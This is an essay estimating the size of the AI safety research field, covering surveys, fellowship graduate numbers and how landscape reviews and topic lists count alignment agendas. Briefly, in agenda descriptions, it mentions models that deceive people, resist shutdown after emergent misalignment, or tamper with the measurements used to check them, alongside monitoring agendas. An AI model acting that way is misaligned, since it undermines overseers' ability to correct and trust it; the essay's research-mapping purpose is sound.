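At 40% coverage, 926 respondents represent 2,315 people. The close agreement is reassuring, but the estimate depends on which group is used to measure coverage. Only 19% of the members of Giving What We Can, who pledge part of their income to charity, identified themselves in the 2018 survey, and using that figure would have doubled the estimate. Rethink Priorities sensibly rejected it because many people who take the pledge have little to do with the community.

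*Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* gives a figure of about 450 people working on AI safety among some 2,000 highly engaged effective altruists in 2021. The figure probably comes from 80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021), which estimates 430 for 2019, the same number tlevin used. 80,000 Hours extrapolated the 430 from the 2019 survey rather than counting respondents. AI made up 18% of the answers that the most engaged people gave when asked what they worked on, and 80,000 Hours multiplied that share by a population of about 2,300.

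In October 2021, 80,000 Hours added a correction saying that the 2,300 included people at levels 4 and 5, not just level 5. Rethink Priorities put level 5 at 1,140 people, and 18% of that is about 205. The larger figure of 417, which is 18% of 2,315, still holds for both levels combined, since 80,000 Hours found that the answers at level 4 were very similar.

Even then, the figure isn't limited to technical researchers, because "AI" covered governance and anything else respondents considered work on the problem. Respondents could also choose several areas, and 80,000 Hours scaled the answers to add up to 100%, so more than 18% of respondents may have chosen AI. The survey also leaves out safety researchers who aren't effective altruists. McAleese found only 363 technical and non-technical researchers in 2022, but that doesn't contradict the 450, because the two figures describe different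 groups.

### A survey of alignment researchers

In early 2024 AE Studio, a company that does some alignment research, surveyed the field. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports about 125 responses from alignment researchers, nearly all recruited through posts on LessWrong and the EA Forum. AE Studio gave \$40 to charity for each respondent who had current grant funding, and the donations it lists account for 93 people. Donations stopped on 9 March, according to the original call for responses, *Survey for alignment researchers*, so some later respondents may also have had grants. Cameron Berg, who worked on the survey, said about 80% of respondents had some kind of funding.

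The survey's 125 respondents answered an open invitation, so there is no response rate to show what share of the field it reached. If it reached 40% of alignment researchers, as Rethink Priorities' survey did among engaged effective altruists, there were about 310 of them. If it reached 10%, there were 1,250. Respondents could name their organisation, and comparing those answers with staff numbers would be a start on estimating the share. The published list of 25 organisations includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Redwood Research, but not Google DeepMind. It has separate entries for "AI Safety Camp" and "AISC", which are presumably the same programme. Some respondents were probably trainees, because the list includes that programme, MATS and the Astra Fellowship, which all train people.

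AE Studio also asked how promising respondents found different research directions, grouped as in the 2023 list of live agendas. Respondents rated evaluations and interpretability highest and theoretical work lowest. These ratings don't show how many people work on each agenda, since someone can find interpretability promising and work on something else. Respondents generally thought that existing agendas covered the plausible approaches poorly. There doesn't seem to be a comparable survey from 2025 or 2026, so the popularity of each direction may have changed since.

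### What the fellowship figures cover

Training programmes have grown very large relative to estimates of the field's size. A forum review of hiring needs, based on material collected in April 2026, projected that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships that year, across about 20 programmes. Some of these programmes seem to train policy researchers, although the figure appears in the review's discussion of technical work. The review also gives a guess of several hundred people a year finishing governance fellowships. If 500 of them are included in the total, the remaining 1,500 to 2,000 are technical fellows.

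The total also mixes very different programmes. Clay's profiles, which cover several years of nine well-known fellowships, add up to less than a third of the number expected in 2026 alone. His dataset is incomplete, with 67 profiles for the Pivotal fellowship, which now reports 129 alumni over seven cohorts. But the gap is so wide that the 2026 total probably includes many people from newer, shorter or remote programmes.

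Neither the review nor the programmes explain how the total treats people who attend more than one fellowship. ERA's *Our Summer 2026 Fellows* includes a researcher who had already completed the technical fellowships LASR and MATS. Pivotal lists Anthropic's fellowship among the places where its alumni have gone to work, so a programme's successful graduates can include people who are new trainees elsewhere.

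Clay found that 139 of his 647 alumni, or 21.5%, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship he was studying and 72 had done one after it, so 13 had done both. The 647 alumni attended at least 799 programmes in total, or 1.23 each. Dividing by that average would reduce 2,000–2,500 graduates to about 1,620–2,020 people. This probably corrects too much for a single year, because many people take their fellowships in different years. But the dataset appears to miss some repeats. It records nine links between GovAI and the IAPS fellowship, but lists another fellowship for only four of its 12 IAPS alumni.

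### What alumni do next

MATS reports that 80% of its pre-2025 alumni went on to work on AI safety. An earlier evaluation, posted by utilistrutil, found that 78% of 72 alumni from the programme's first four cohorts were working on alignment. Clay's figure across several technical and governance programmes is also about 80%, but he judged who counted as working in AI safety quickly and by eye, without a formal definition. His profiles include people who were still on a fellowship, which could have raised the share.

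These figures don't all describe full-time jobs. MATS followed up with the scholars who had stayed for an extension after one of its 2024 programmes. Within five months, 61% were working full time on AI safety and another 22% were doing some safety-related work. The combined 83% is close to the usual figure, but a count of full-time workers should use 61%. A third of the scholars were doing independent research, so most staff lists would miss them.

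The alumni who answer surveys may also be the more successful ones. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of 123 responses to a 2025 survey, describes the sample as heavily skewed towards engaged and successful people. And MATS is among the most selective programmes, so its 80% figure is a poor guide to what all 2,000 or more fellows will do.

### New entrants and the size of the field

If one fellow in ten took a full-time technical post, 200 to 250 people would join the field in a year, equal to 33–41% of the 604 on the 2025 staff list. That is roughly the intake the list's growth requires, because a field of 604 growing at 30% a year adds about 180 people and also has to replace anyone who leaves.

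AE Studio's survey offers a rough check. About a quarter of the alignment researchers who responded had worked in the field for a year or less, and about 60% for under two years. In a field of 604, those shares would mean 150 to 180 new researchers a year, not counting people who joined and then left. Newcomers may be more active on the forums, which would make these figures too high.

A conversion rate of 10% therefore fits the staff list, and the difficulty comes from 80%. Let $F$ be the number of fellows in a year, $c$ the share who take full-time posts, $g$ the field's growth rate and $x$ the share of its workers who leave each year. If everyone enters through a fellowship, the size of the field is

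$$N = \frac{cF}{g + x}.$$

The table uses 30% for $g$ and a guess of 10% for $x$. It treats all the fellows as technical, so the larger results are probably too high.

| Fellows who take full-time posts | Entrants a year | Share of the 604 on the list | Size of field that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200–250 | 33–41% | 500–625 |
| 30% | 600–750 | 99–124% | 1,500–1,875 |
| 61% | 1,220–1,525 | 202–252% | 3,050–3,810 |
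| 80% | 1,600–2,000 | 265–331% | 4,000–5,000 |

Many researchers join the field without doing a fellowship, for example after a doctorate or a job in industry. Counting them would raise the estimate of the field's size at every conversion rate.

Low conversion is probably the most important explanation. The 80% figure comes from smaller groups that entered the field over several years. Applied to Clay's 218 MATS profiles, it gives about 174 people, who could easily fit within a field of 604, but ten times as many graduates in one year could not. Hiring managers also say they are short of senior researchers who can work without supervision and mentor others, whereas most fellows are junior. That would leave many graduates without a job, and may be one reason 11% of Clay's alumni took another fellowship.

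Double counting explains much less, because even the full correction from Clay's data removes only about a fifth of the fellows. Eighty percent of those left would still be at least 1,300 people.

People leaving the field can't explain the difference either. For 1,600 entrants to produce growth of only 180, more than 1,400 people would have to leave in a year, over twice the number on the staff list. Departures could matter at lower conversion rates, but nobody has published a reliable rate.

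Some fellows already work in the field, so their finishing a programme doesn't add anyone to it. It is hard to measure how many fellows this describes. In one introductory alignment course run from Cambridge, 18 of the 342 people admitted were already working on AI safety, and the share may be higher in advanced programmes. More than 40% of the first cohort in the *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research* later joined the company full time. If an estimator had already counted them as part of Anthropic's safety team, hiring them would not change the count. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* omits most trainees, so such fellows probably account for few of the 604.

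Leaving trainees out has a larger effect on estimates of labour. MATS's autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks. If all 2,000 to 2,500 fellows worked full time for ten weeks, they would supply

$$2{,}000 \times \tfrac{10}{52} \approx 385 \quad\text{to}\quad 2{,}500 \times \tfrac{10}{52} \approx 480$$

person-years, or 64–80% as much labour as the people on the staff list. Part-time programmes would lower this, and much of the time goes on learning, but many fellows do research as they learn, and 75% of the MATS extension scholars published something.

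The remaining explanation is that the field is undercounted, which is very likely part of the answer because the staff list leaves out so many independent researchers. In April 2026, people who run training programmes spoke of a few thousand researchers, apparently including those who work on policy. At the growth rate in the table, a field of that size could absorb about half the fellows each year, so the fellowship figures are compatible with both Todd's "thousands" and McAleese's 604.

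The same number of fellows could graduate whether the field is small and hires one in ten of them or large and hires half. Following named alumni for several years, and counting each person once, would help to distinguish these cases. Clay lists the share of fellows still working in AI safety one, two and three years after a fellowship as an open question that his dataset could answer.

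## Agendas listed by hand in landscape reviews

Landscape reviews are the main sources on what alignment researchers work on, which headcounts don't show. Most of their editors wanted to help donors, newcomers or other researchers find their way around the field rather than count its agendas, and they divided the work into whatever units suited their readers.

### Reviews before 2023

Thomas Larsen's *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* (2022) names several earlier overviews, whose titles show that they divided the field into different units. Larks, a forum author, published a yearly "Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison", which assessed organisations mainly to guide donations. Evan Hubinger's 2020 post, "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI", counts plans for a whole system. Andrew Critch wrote about "research areas",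 each of which can contain many agendas.

Hubinger's 11 plans can't serve as a baseline for later counts of agendas, because one plan may need several agendas, and an agenda such as interpretability may be part of several plans.

Larsen's own overview has a table with a row for each organisation or team, giving the problem it works on, its approach and its size. The row for Truthful AI, for example, gives deception as the problem and puts the team at about ten people with one research project. Organisations are easier to count than agendas because they have names and staff, but the number of rows can differ from the number of agendas, since organisations can share an agenda or have several. In a 2025 review arranged by topic, a group called Truthful AI appears under three entries.

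### How the Shallow Reviews are made

The three Shallow Reviews list agendas directly. Gavin Leech, whose estimate of relevant academic work became one of Hilton's inputs, wrote *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* in November 2023. In December 2024, technicalities, Stag and colleagues updated the list in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*. Stephen McAleese, who made the staff lists of 2022 and 2025, was one of those colleagues. Leech's organisation, Arb Research, published *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* in December 2025.

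There doesn't seem to be a 2026 edition yet. Since the earlier ones came out in November or December, one could still appear this year.

The editors call the reviews shallow because they are not specialists in most of the work and spend little time on each entry, but their search has become much more thorough.

| Edition | How the editors found entries | Time per entry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Leech had heard of the work, and at least one person had recently been doing it | not stated |
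| 2024 | The previous list, papers scraped from arXiv and machine learning conferences, and every Alignment Forum post, with a closer look at 100 of them | about one hour |
| 2025 | Every arXiv paper on alignment, all Alignment Forum posts and a year of Twitter | about two hours |

Leech had no funding for the 2023 edition. Small donors and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, paid for the next one, and Coefficient Giving paid for the 2025 edition. By then the editors had a software pipeline for processing papers. When a reader of *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* asked how much AI had helped with the writing, the editors replied that they had written all of it themselves and had documented where they used language models.

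The intended scope widened between the first two editions. In 2023 Leech did not look for work by academics and ordinary company researchers who don't describe it as alignment. In 2024 the editors tried to find such work. McAleese's critics had said his staff lists missed the same kind of work. All three editions leave out most policy research. The 2025 editors say they try to include early-stage ideas but mostly fail, and end up with "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems somebody can already write a paper about.

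Most entries follow a template, which in 2023 had a one-sentence summary, a theory of change (how success would reduce risk), some researchers' names, estimated FTEs, the year's outputs, critiques, funders and a rough figure for resources. It also had a line for five criteria from the alignment theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, including operational security. Leech put a question mark on that line in every entry to remind readers how little they know about one another.

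The 2024 editors dropped that line and added three fields: the standard alignment problems the agenda could help with, its broad approach (such as engineering or mathematics), and its "target case", which is how difficult alignment would have to be for the agenda to matter. An agenda for the optimistic case might assume that a model's written reasoning is honest, while one for the worst case assumes that models seek power and hide it well.

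The FTE estimates became vaguer after 2023, when Leech gave single numbers, often with a question mark. Later editions mostly use bands such as 1–10 or 10–50. The 2024 edition first listed Alex Altair's project, Dovetail, at 1–10. He told the editors that it had averaged two people that year, and they changed the estimate.

The editors also warn against treating the entries as separate units. Leech wrote in 2023 that his categories had "substantial overlap", and that he did not distinguish between huge laboratories, individuals and loose networks of people working on similar things. He expected the list to contain more than ten false claims. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* calls an agenda "an odd unit", partly because it can be larger than one team. It also leaves out exploratory research that has no manifesto.

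The entries overlap in the outputs they list. In the 2025 edition, the paper *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* appears under OpenAI, character training, emergent misalignment and model diffing, so adding up the outputs under each entry counts it four times.

### Counting the entries

The 2023 and 2024 reviews give no total for the agendas they list. Leech summarises his taxonomy as four branches, but his list has a fifth heading for laboratories with mixed efforts. The 2025 editors describe their review as a list of lists with 800 links, which is a count of references, not agendas.

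The table below counts entries at two levels. A top heading is a numbered part of the list, such as "Control the thing". A lowest-level entry is the smallest heading that names a line of work or a group. The count leaves out appendices, "see also" notes, and headings that only group other entries. It includes work that the editors say is not an agenda, such as the search for odd behaviour in models, which the 2024 edition calls "an input".

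| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Top headings | 5 | 6 |
| Lowest-level entries | 57 | 68 |
| – under a topic | 51 | 47 |
| – under laboratories or "Miscellaneous" | 6 | 21 |

One heading in the 2024 edition, for task decomposition, has a note beneath it but no entries. Counting it would give 69.

The number of agendas rose by 19% or fell by 8% in thirteen months, depending on the row. The whole increase comes from the "Miscellaneous" heading, where the editors put groups that are hard to classify or pursue several agendas. Two of the 21 entries there have no agenda. The entry for the Center for Human-Compatible AI only refers readers to other entries, and the MIRI entry is a note that MIRI has become a governance organisation and is now out of scope. The editors thought that so much good work under "Miscellaneous" meant that their taxonomy was wrong, or that research doesn't fit a tree structure.

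The number of top-level headings is even less informative. It rose from five to six because the editors added "Safety by design" for ways of avoiding deep learning. That heading has one entry, for the company Conjecture, which the 2023 edition had placed under theory.

### What happened to the entries of 2023

Matching the entries of the two editions by name, people and description shows how the total rose from 57 to 68. These matches involve judgement, so another reader might put a few entries in different rows.

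| | Entries in 2023 | Entries in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Carried over one to one | 39 | 39 |
| Merged in pairs | 6 | 3 |
| No successor in the main list | 12 | – |
| Split off from an existing entry | – | 2 |
| New topics | – | 9 |
| New organisations under "Miscellaneous" | – | 15 |
| Total | 57 | 68 |

More than a dozen of the 39 agendas reappeared under a different name. The editors renamed "prosaic alignment", the 2023 edition's term for the ordinary methods companies use to train chatbots, to "iterative alignment" because they thought the people doing the work should accept its name. "Shard theory", which models an agent's motives as a collection of smaller influences, became "(Descendents of) shard theory" as its authors moved towards experiments.

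An agenda's name can also stay the same while the people working on it change. In 2023 "mechanistic anomaly detection" was an entry for Redwood Research, with five named researchers who studied models that tamper with the measurements used to check on them. The 2024 entry under the same name lists two other people and describes a more general method: learning what a model's normal functioning looks like and flagging any departure from it. This appears in the table as one agenda that survived, but the 2024 entry could equally be a new agenda that began after the first had ended.

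Most of the mergers followed suggestions from readers or Leech. The 2023 edition lists activation engineering (changing a model's internal activity to steer its output) twice, under interpretability and under control. A reader proposed merging the two entries, and the next edition lists it once. Leech had also hoped that two projects to make AI systems prove their actions safe would merge, and a year later they share an entry called "Guaranteed safe AI".

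Of the 12 entries without a successor, the 2024 editors moved one, a Prague group's research on how language models interact, to a list of inactive work. They put another, Anthropic's "externalised reasoning oversight", under agendas with no public outputs that year. This agenda aimed to train models to reason in readable English and to use that reasoning to supervise them. It reappeared in 2025 as "chain of thought monitoring", with an estimated 10–100 FTEs and papers from several companies. The 2024 edition also had an entry for a related proposal, with one FTE. Someone who tracked agendas only by name would count one as ended and two as new.

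Most of the 26 entries in the last three rows before the total don't represent new research either. Two are splits. Twelve of the 15 new organisation entries, including four for OpenAI, belong to an organisation or group leader that the 2023 edition had already mentioned. Three of the nine new topics had also appeared in 2023 in another form. Cadenza, a group that builds lie detectors for language models, and latent adversarial training, which attacks a model's internal state to expose bad behaviour, appeared inside other entries. Dovetail is a project of Alex Altair, who was already listed under research on optimisation.

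That leaves nine entries that could be new research, and some of those existed before 2023. McAleese had counted four people at Apart Research in 2022, and the list's editors added the neuroscientist Andrew Saxe's laboratory, which works only partly on safety, after they had started looking for academics. The list lost 12 entries and at most nine agendas started, so the actual number of agendas may well have fallen slightly that year, even though the list grew by 11.

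### Finer divisions in 2025

The 2025 edition regroups the list, largely by whether researchers work on a model's behaviour from outside ("black-box safety") or on its internals ("white-box safety"). Black-box safety alone has 25 lowest-level entries, while the 2024 edition has about eight that clearly cover the same topics. Interpretability has at least seven entries in 2025 and evaluations at least five, so the 2025 edition has at least 37 entries, and its cross-references point to many more.

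Some of the increase reflects new research agendas. One example is emergent misalignment, the discovery that training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it behave badly in general, for example by deceiving people or resisting shutdown. Arb Research calls it a new agenda and lists 17 outputs and 10–50 FTEs for it. No entry in the earlier editions resembles it.

Iterative alignment, by contrast, was a single entry in both 2023 and 2024, and the editors doubted that it was an agenda at all. In 2025 it has six entries, covering work during and after a model's main training, the use of models to improve other models, a technique called inoculation prompting, and two ways of influencing a finished model. Over the same period, the editors' estimate of the workforce fell from about 1,000 people to "more than 500 in some sense". Both changes are probably weak evidence of what companies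 were doing.

Individual papers make the effect of regrouping clearer, since a paper doesn't change when an editor moves it:

| Paper | Entry in 2024 | Entry in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| *Deliberative Alignment* | Iterative alignment | Model specs and constitutions |
| *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* | Assistance games / reward learning | RL safety |
| *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* | Center for AI Safety, under "Miscellaneous" | Harm reduction for open weights |

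All three 2025 entries have new headings, but each contains work that the editors had listed a year before. The study of odd model behaviour also changed status. The editors said in 2023 and 2024 that it was not an agenda, but in 2025 they list much the same research, with some of the same examples, as an agenda called "model psychopathology", and give it a theory of change and 5–20 FTEs.

The same edition of Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also lists the standard alignment problems that agendas address, and counting those problems instead of methods gives a much coarser count. Its website links 24 agendas to a single problem, that human values are fragile and hard to specify, and only six to corrigibility, the problem of making an agent that lets people correct it or switch it off.

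### Interpretability in three editions

Interpretability has had several entries in every edition, so its divisions are easier to follow than most.

| 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious mechanistic interpretability | Good-enough mechanistic interpretability; sparse autoencoders | Reverse engineering; sparse coding; model diffing; pragmatic interpretability |
| Causal abstractions | Causal abstractions | Causal abstractions |
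| Activation engineering, in two places | Activation engineering, under control | Inference-time steering, under black-box safety, with a cross-reference to activation engineering |
| Indirect deception monitoring, under control | Indirect deception monitoring; Cadenza, both under control | Lie and deception detectors, under white-box safety |

The top row changed most. In 2023 the aim was to reconstruct a network completely by finding every circuit in it, and to work out from the circuits whether the model would do anything bad. A year later the editors wrote that most groups no longer wanted a full reconstruction, only a model of the network principled enough to reveal things like deception. They renamed the entry to reflect this and gave sparse autoencoders, which in 2023 had been one of the outputs listed under ambitious interpretability, a separate entry. A sparse autoencoder breaks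 a network's activity down into a large set of features, few of which are active at once, in the hope that each will correspond to a concept people can recognise.

By 2025, *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* listed "Reverse engineering" and "Pragmatic interpretability" as separate entries. The first keeps the goal of working out a model's internal algorithm. The second uses lightweight tools on specific safety problems and tests them on proxy tasks. Another entry, "Model diffing", covers the study of what changes inside a model when someone fine-tunes it.

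Part of this division reflects a real disagreement about strategy. People who want to understand a whole network choose different things to study than people who want a working detector soon, so listing them separately makes sense. But even within one part of the field, the number of entries didn't track the number of people. Sparse autoencoders were in use before they had an entry, and causal abstractions stayed a single entry while its estimated workforce grew from 1–10 to 10–30 people.

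The number of outputs also doesn't show whether people still believe in an approach. Sparse coding has 44 outputs in the 2025 edition, more than reverse engineering with 33, but its list of critiques includes a report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which got negative results with sparse autoencoders and gave them lower priority.

The causal abstractions row is unusual because the editors barely changed how they listed that field. They divided evaluations more like the field in the top row. Five of the 2025 entries for evaluations have 69 papers between them on the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety website. Thirty-four of those are under general capability evaluations, so the other four entries average fewer than nine each.

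### The Graveyard and turnover over five years

Leech wrote in his introduction to the 2023 edition that "the live agendas have changed completely" in the five years since he entered the field. If that is right, the lists from 2018 and 2023 would have no agendas in common, so a rise or fall in the total would mean little.

Leech says in a footnote that the claim holds unless one groups agendas under something as vague as "ontology identification", the study of how advanced AI systems represent the world. Turnover, like the number of agendas, therefore depends on how finely they are divided. Leech promised to check again in 2028 and guessed that a couple of the 2023 agendas would still be around.

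The best evidence for his claim is an appendix called the "Graveyard", which lists at least 17 abandoned lines of work, many from the years the earlier reviews covered. They include logical inductors (a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims), quantilizers (agents that pick at random from their better options instead of taking the best one) and impact measures (penalties for an agent that changes the world too much).

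But nine of the 17 entries in the Graveyard have a note on what became of the idea. Impact measures became "power aversion". Debate, in which two AI systems argue so that a human can judge between them, "is now called Critiques". Iterated amplification, a scheme for building a strong supervisor out of many weaker ones, became part of critiques and recursive reward modelling. Leech says that oracle AI, a system that only answers questions, has become universal rather than died out, since nearly every language model now counts as one. Because these nine ideas changed their name or joined something else, the Graveyard is weaker evidence of turnover than a list of dead agendas would be.

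Some renamed agendas later went back to their old names. Debate did so in the 2025 edition, which lists papers on new debate protocols, on debate between AI systems about disputed claims, and on how debate could support a case that a system is safe. A reader of the 2023 edition was "very surprised" not to find iterated amplification in the list, presumably because the edition mentions it only in the Graveyard.

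The loss of 12 entries out of 57 between 2023 and 2024 gives another way to check the claim. If the same share disappeared each year for five years, the fraction left would be

$$\left(\frac{45}{57}\right)^5 \approx 0.31.$$

About 17 of the 57 agendas would remain in 2028. The number could be higher, because agendas that survive their early years are probably more likely to last than the rest, and because entries such as externalised reasoning oversight can return. It could be lower if one counts only agendas that keep their people and method as well as their name. Complete turnover still looks unlikely unless "agenda" is defined very narrowly.

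### Omissions and search effort

Readers' comments show how much each list depended on what its editors happened to know. Steven Byrnes's brain-based agenda had an entry in 2023 but was missing from the 2024 edition when it came out. After he mentioned this in a comment, the editors restored the entry, adding it to the 67 already listed. His research had continued all along, so a comparison of the two lists as first published would have wrongly counted the agenda as ended.

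Readers of *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* found similar gaps. One noted that the list left out surrounding untrusted models with filters, monitors and weaker trusted models. The review now has an entry for this, "Safety scaffolds", and Leech credits the reader with resolving the gap. Another suggested self-other overlap, which trains a model to represent itself and others in similar ways, and the 2024 edition lists it among AE Studio's outputs. Leech called the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's new research "one big omission". He had also written that it was unclear whether anyone was still reverse-engineering models by hand. A researcher in the field replied that three quarters of his trainees' work did that, and the entry now describes this work as "alive and well".

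Errors can also raise a count. A reader of the 2024 edition noticed that its spreadsheet listed the Center for AI Safety twice, once by its full name and once as "CAIS", with mostly the same data in both rows.

These corrections came from people who happened to read the post and comment. A more thorough search finds the same kind of missing entry systematically, so it raises the count even if nobody starts any new research. Suppose agenda $i$ produces $n_i$ papers or posts in a year, and the editors come across each one independently with probability $q$. They find the agenda if they see at least one of its outputs, so the expected number of agendas on the list is

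$$\sum_i \left[1 - (1 - q)^{n_i}\right].$$

In a hypothetical field, 40 large agendas produce ten outputs each and 40 small ones produce one each. Editors who see 30% of the outputs will find about 39 of the large agendas and 12 of the small ones, or 51 in total. If they see 90% the next year, they will find all 40 large agendas and 36 small ones, or 76 in total, so their list will grow by about half even though the field has not changed.

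Nearly all the extra entries in this example are small, so a better search makes the average agenda look smaller. A reader could mistake this for the field splitting into smaller agendas. The Shallow Reviews are prone to this because many of their entries are tiny. The 2023 edition lists one FTE each for Byrnes's agenda, research on boundaries between agents, and research on predictions that influence what they predict. If the editors overlook such an agenda one year and find it the next, it looks new.

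Editors who spend more time on a topic can also end up splitting it, because they are more likely to notice that two groups under the same heading disagree about the method. Having many papers to list encourages splitting too, because a heading with a hundred links is hard to use. But editors who want a readable list have a reason to merge or drop small entries, and the 2025 editors complain that theirs is still too long.

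The simplest way to tell growth in research apart from greater search effort would be to run the 2025 search on papers and posts from 2023 and sort the results under the 2025 headings. Agendas in this new 2023 list but not in Leech's would be ones he had missed or grouped differently, and any increase from the new list to the 2025 edition would be much better evidence of new research. Nobody seems to have tried this, although most of the papers and posts are still online and the editors have published their pipeline.

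## Agenda counts from taxonomies, funders' lists and text clustering

Taxonomies, funders' lists and text clustering divide the field by topic, whereas landscape reviews start from research that somebody is doing. A count of topics differs from a count of agendas because a list of topics can include one that nobody is working on, and can put rival approaches to a problem under one heading.

A taxonomy that a postdoc at CHAI posted in 2025 lists scalable oversight (supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check) as a single topic. The examples given are debate, iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and weak-to-strong generalisation, which a reviewer counting agendas could reasonably list as four.

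A topic can also keep growing after it stops being a safety agenda. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field with data up to June 2026, counts arXiv papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The count rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. According to the history, RLHF had become standard practice in machine learning, so most of those papers don't belong to a safety agenda.

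### Topic lists from 2025 and 2026

In early 2025 Open Philanthropy offered about \$40 million for technical safety research. Its *A Call for AI Safety Research* explains that it chose the topics with its technical advisers, looking for areas where research had "high leverage". The guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), describes 21 research areas. It marks the funder's favourites with a star and topics with a high bar for funding with a dagger, and encourages undecided applicants to avoid the latter. The 21 areas are grouped into five categories, and Open Philanthropy estimates that the guide offers about a hundred example projects, so the number of agendas depends on which level is counted.

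Some of the 21 areas are broad. "Alternatives to adversarial training" covers any new way to prevent a model's worst-case bad behaviour, other than finding inputs that cause it and training the model on them. The guide names three promising lines of work: searching a model's internal activity for triggers, training on a set of harmful behaviours, and teaching the model to reason about its developer's rules. The 2024 Shallow Review had an entry for searching for triggers and put reasoning about the developer's rules under iterative alignment.

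The CHAI taxonomy has 31 topics in eight groups. Its author describes the last group, which includes fairness and interface design, as less associated with safety. Excluding that group leaves 27 topics.

In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) used a much finer list because they wanted to tell funders which research would reduce risk most per dollar. They started mainly from a 2024 review of open problems in language model safety, then asked about 15 experts what to add, remove or reword. The final list had 105 sub-areas in 20 categories. They say they balanced coverage against keeping the survey manageable, so the total partly depends on how long a questionnaire they thought experts would accept.

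O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written publications used as examples of the sub-areas, and 53 responded. The respondents made 546 assessments, an average of 5.2 per sub-area, but spread them unevenly. The team excluded 29 sub-areas with too few ratings, leaving 76. People may still work on the excluded sub-areas, since each had at least some published research and only about a tenth of the invited researchers took part. The ranking is also fragile, because the top sub-area, on how new capabilities emerge as models grow, had three ratings for importance and four for tractability.

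*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists what AI scientists from different parts of the world, meeting at a conference, thought people should study. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* has 18 "directions" in its main table of events, but elsewhere sorts 17 into four families. It also mentions publication data for "23 of those directions", which can't be right if there are only 18. Its directions include governance, field-building and the growth of AI capabilities, so the number of technical ones is lower.

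Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety counts about 70 agendas in its 2025 list. The table compares that list with the topic lists.

| List | Purpose | Broad groups | Items |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Genealogy of AI Safety* | trace the field's history | 4 | 17 or 18 |
| Open Philanthropy | invite grant applications | 5 | 21 |
| CHAI postdoc | map technical research | 8 | 27 or 31 |
| Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety | describe current work | – | about 70 |
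| O'Brien and colleagues | rank research for funders | 20 | 76 or 105 |

The four lists from 2025 range from 21 to 105 items, a fivefold difference that can't reflect change in the field. Much of the difference comes from how finely each list divides the field. O'Brien and colleagues' 20 categories are close in number to Open Philanthropy's 21 areas, and their 105 sub-areas are close to Open Philanthropy's hundred or so projects.

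The two lists also differ in scope and in how finely they divide topics, so no fixed ratio would convert one count into the other. O'Brien and colleagues include computer security, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, and theoretical questions about why large neural networks learn as well as they do. The Shallow Review leaves out secure data centres and general work on capabilities. O'Brien and colleagues' list is longer, but it isn't more detailed everywhere. It puts evaluations of deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion in one sub-area, while the Shallow Review has a separate entry for situational awareness.

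### The five clusters of 2022

Text clustering seems to avoid these decisions, because software groups the papers. The best-known attempt for alignment is Kirchner and colleagues' *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), now more than four years old. They collected alignment writing from many sources and analysed 2,845 items from the Alignment Forum and arXiv, the two largest sources that didn't duplicate each other.

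They used SPECTER, a language model trained on scientific papers, to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts on similar subjects should get similar vectors. They then grouped the vectors with the k-means algorithm. The analyst chooses the number of clusters, $k$, and the algorithm starts with $k$ central points. It assigns each text to the nearest point, moves each point to the average of its texts' vectors, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

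Kirchner and colleagues chose five clusters:

| Cluster | Subject |
|---|---|
| Agent alignment | systems that act in a real or simulated environment |
| Alignment foundations | theories of agency and decision-making |
| Tool alignment | systems that classify, predict or generate without acting as agents |
| AI governance | policy and institutions |
| Value alignment | learning human preferences and making systems respect them |

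The published cluster sizes add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the number of items from the two sources, so they aren't a reliable measure of each cluster's share of the field.

The clusters are also much broader than agendas, and Kirchner and colleagues warn that articles in the same cluster need not share an agenda. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) gives interpretability, scalable oversight and the alignment of language models as examples of tool alignment, and interpretability alone has at least seven entries in the 2025 Shallow Review. The 2024 paper also gives adversarial training as an example of both agent alignment and tool alignment, although k-means puts each text in only one cluster.

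Kirchner and colleagues also found that yearly output grew from under 20 articles to over 400. If those figures are for 2017 and 2022, the years usually quoted, output grew by at least

$$\left(\frac{400}{20}\right)^{1/5} - 1 \approx 82\%$$

a year. Some of that growth came from new places to publish, since the Alignment Forum opened only in 2018. The collection method affected the trend as well. The authors' forum summary, *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, says their data at first showed a recent fall in arXiv papers, which they traced to an error and corrected in the published dataset.

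### Why the number of clusters is a choice

The k-means algorithm tries to make each text close to the centre of its cluster. The remaining distance is

$$W(k) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{i \in C_j} \lVert x_i - \mu_j \rVert^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the vector for text $i$, $C_j$ is a cluster and $\mu_j$ is its centre. With the best possible grouping, adding a cluster never increases this distance, and it reaches zero when every text has its own cluster. Minimising it would therefore give 2,845 clusters. Analysts usually plot $W(k)$ and look for a bend, after which extra clusters help much less. Kirchner and colleagues used a plot of this kind and acknowledged a "subjective component" in choosing five. If the curve bends gradually, seven or ten may be just as defensible.

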